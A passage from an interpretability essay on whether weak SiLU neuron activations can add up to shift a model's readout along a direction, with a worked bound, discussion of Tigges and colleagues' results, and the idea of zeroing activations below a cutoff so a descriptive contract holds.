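SiLU is almost never exactly zero. At −3 it is about −0.14, where a ReLU would give 0. Nearly every neuron that runs therefore adds something to the stream, and a part that reads along direction r receives

$$\langle r, h\rangle = \langle r, h_0\rangle + \sum_{\text{strong}} a_i \langle r, w_i\rangle + \sum_{\text{weak}} a_i \langle r, w_i\rangle$$

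h₀ is everything in the stream that didn't come from neurons, such as the outputs of attention heads. The descriptions mainly cover the strong activations. The last sum has the same role as the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder.

If no weak activation is larger than τ, that sum is at most

$$\tau \sum_{\text{weak}} |\langle r, w_i\rangle|$$

An engineer can calculate the overlaps directly from the weights, but the worst-case shift they imply may be too large to be useful. Suppose 9,220 of 10,000 neurons are weakly active, each with an activation of size 0.01 and an overlap of size 0.03 with r. If the signs of their contributions are random, the neurons together typically shift the reading by about 0.03, which is negligible next to a threshold of 0.5, but if the signs all agree, the shift is about 2.8.

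Tigges and colleagues' result suggests that the weak activations seldom line up in a harmful way on typical text, but it provides little evidence about text chosen to make them do so. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the conclusions of both Goodfire studies depend on which texts the researchers used. It proposes tests on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks. These tests would be valuable, but passing them would not establish a bound.

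The Titanic neuron's weak responses to other voyages are related to its main topic, so the weak activations are not simply noise either. The model may use many such weak signals together. A heuristic argument that treated them as unrelated could therefore underestimate their combined effect.

An engineer could instead run the model with every activation below τ set to zero. The last sum would then be zero on every input, and the contract would describe the altered model instead of the original. If this cutoff worked as well as Tigges and colleagues' removal of the weakest 92.2%, average loss would rise by about 3%, perhaps less after further training. But a tiny change to the input could push many activations across the cutoff at once. The contract would also have to specify, for every allowed input, which neurons exceed the cutoff and by how much, and a description that is right 95% of the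 time against random text can't do that.
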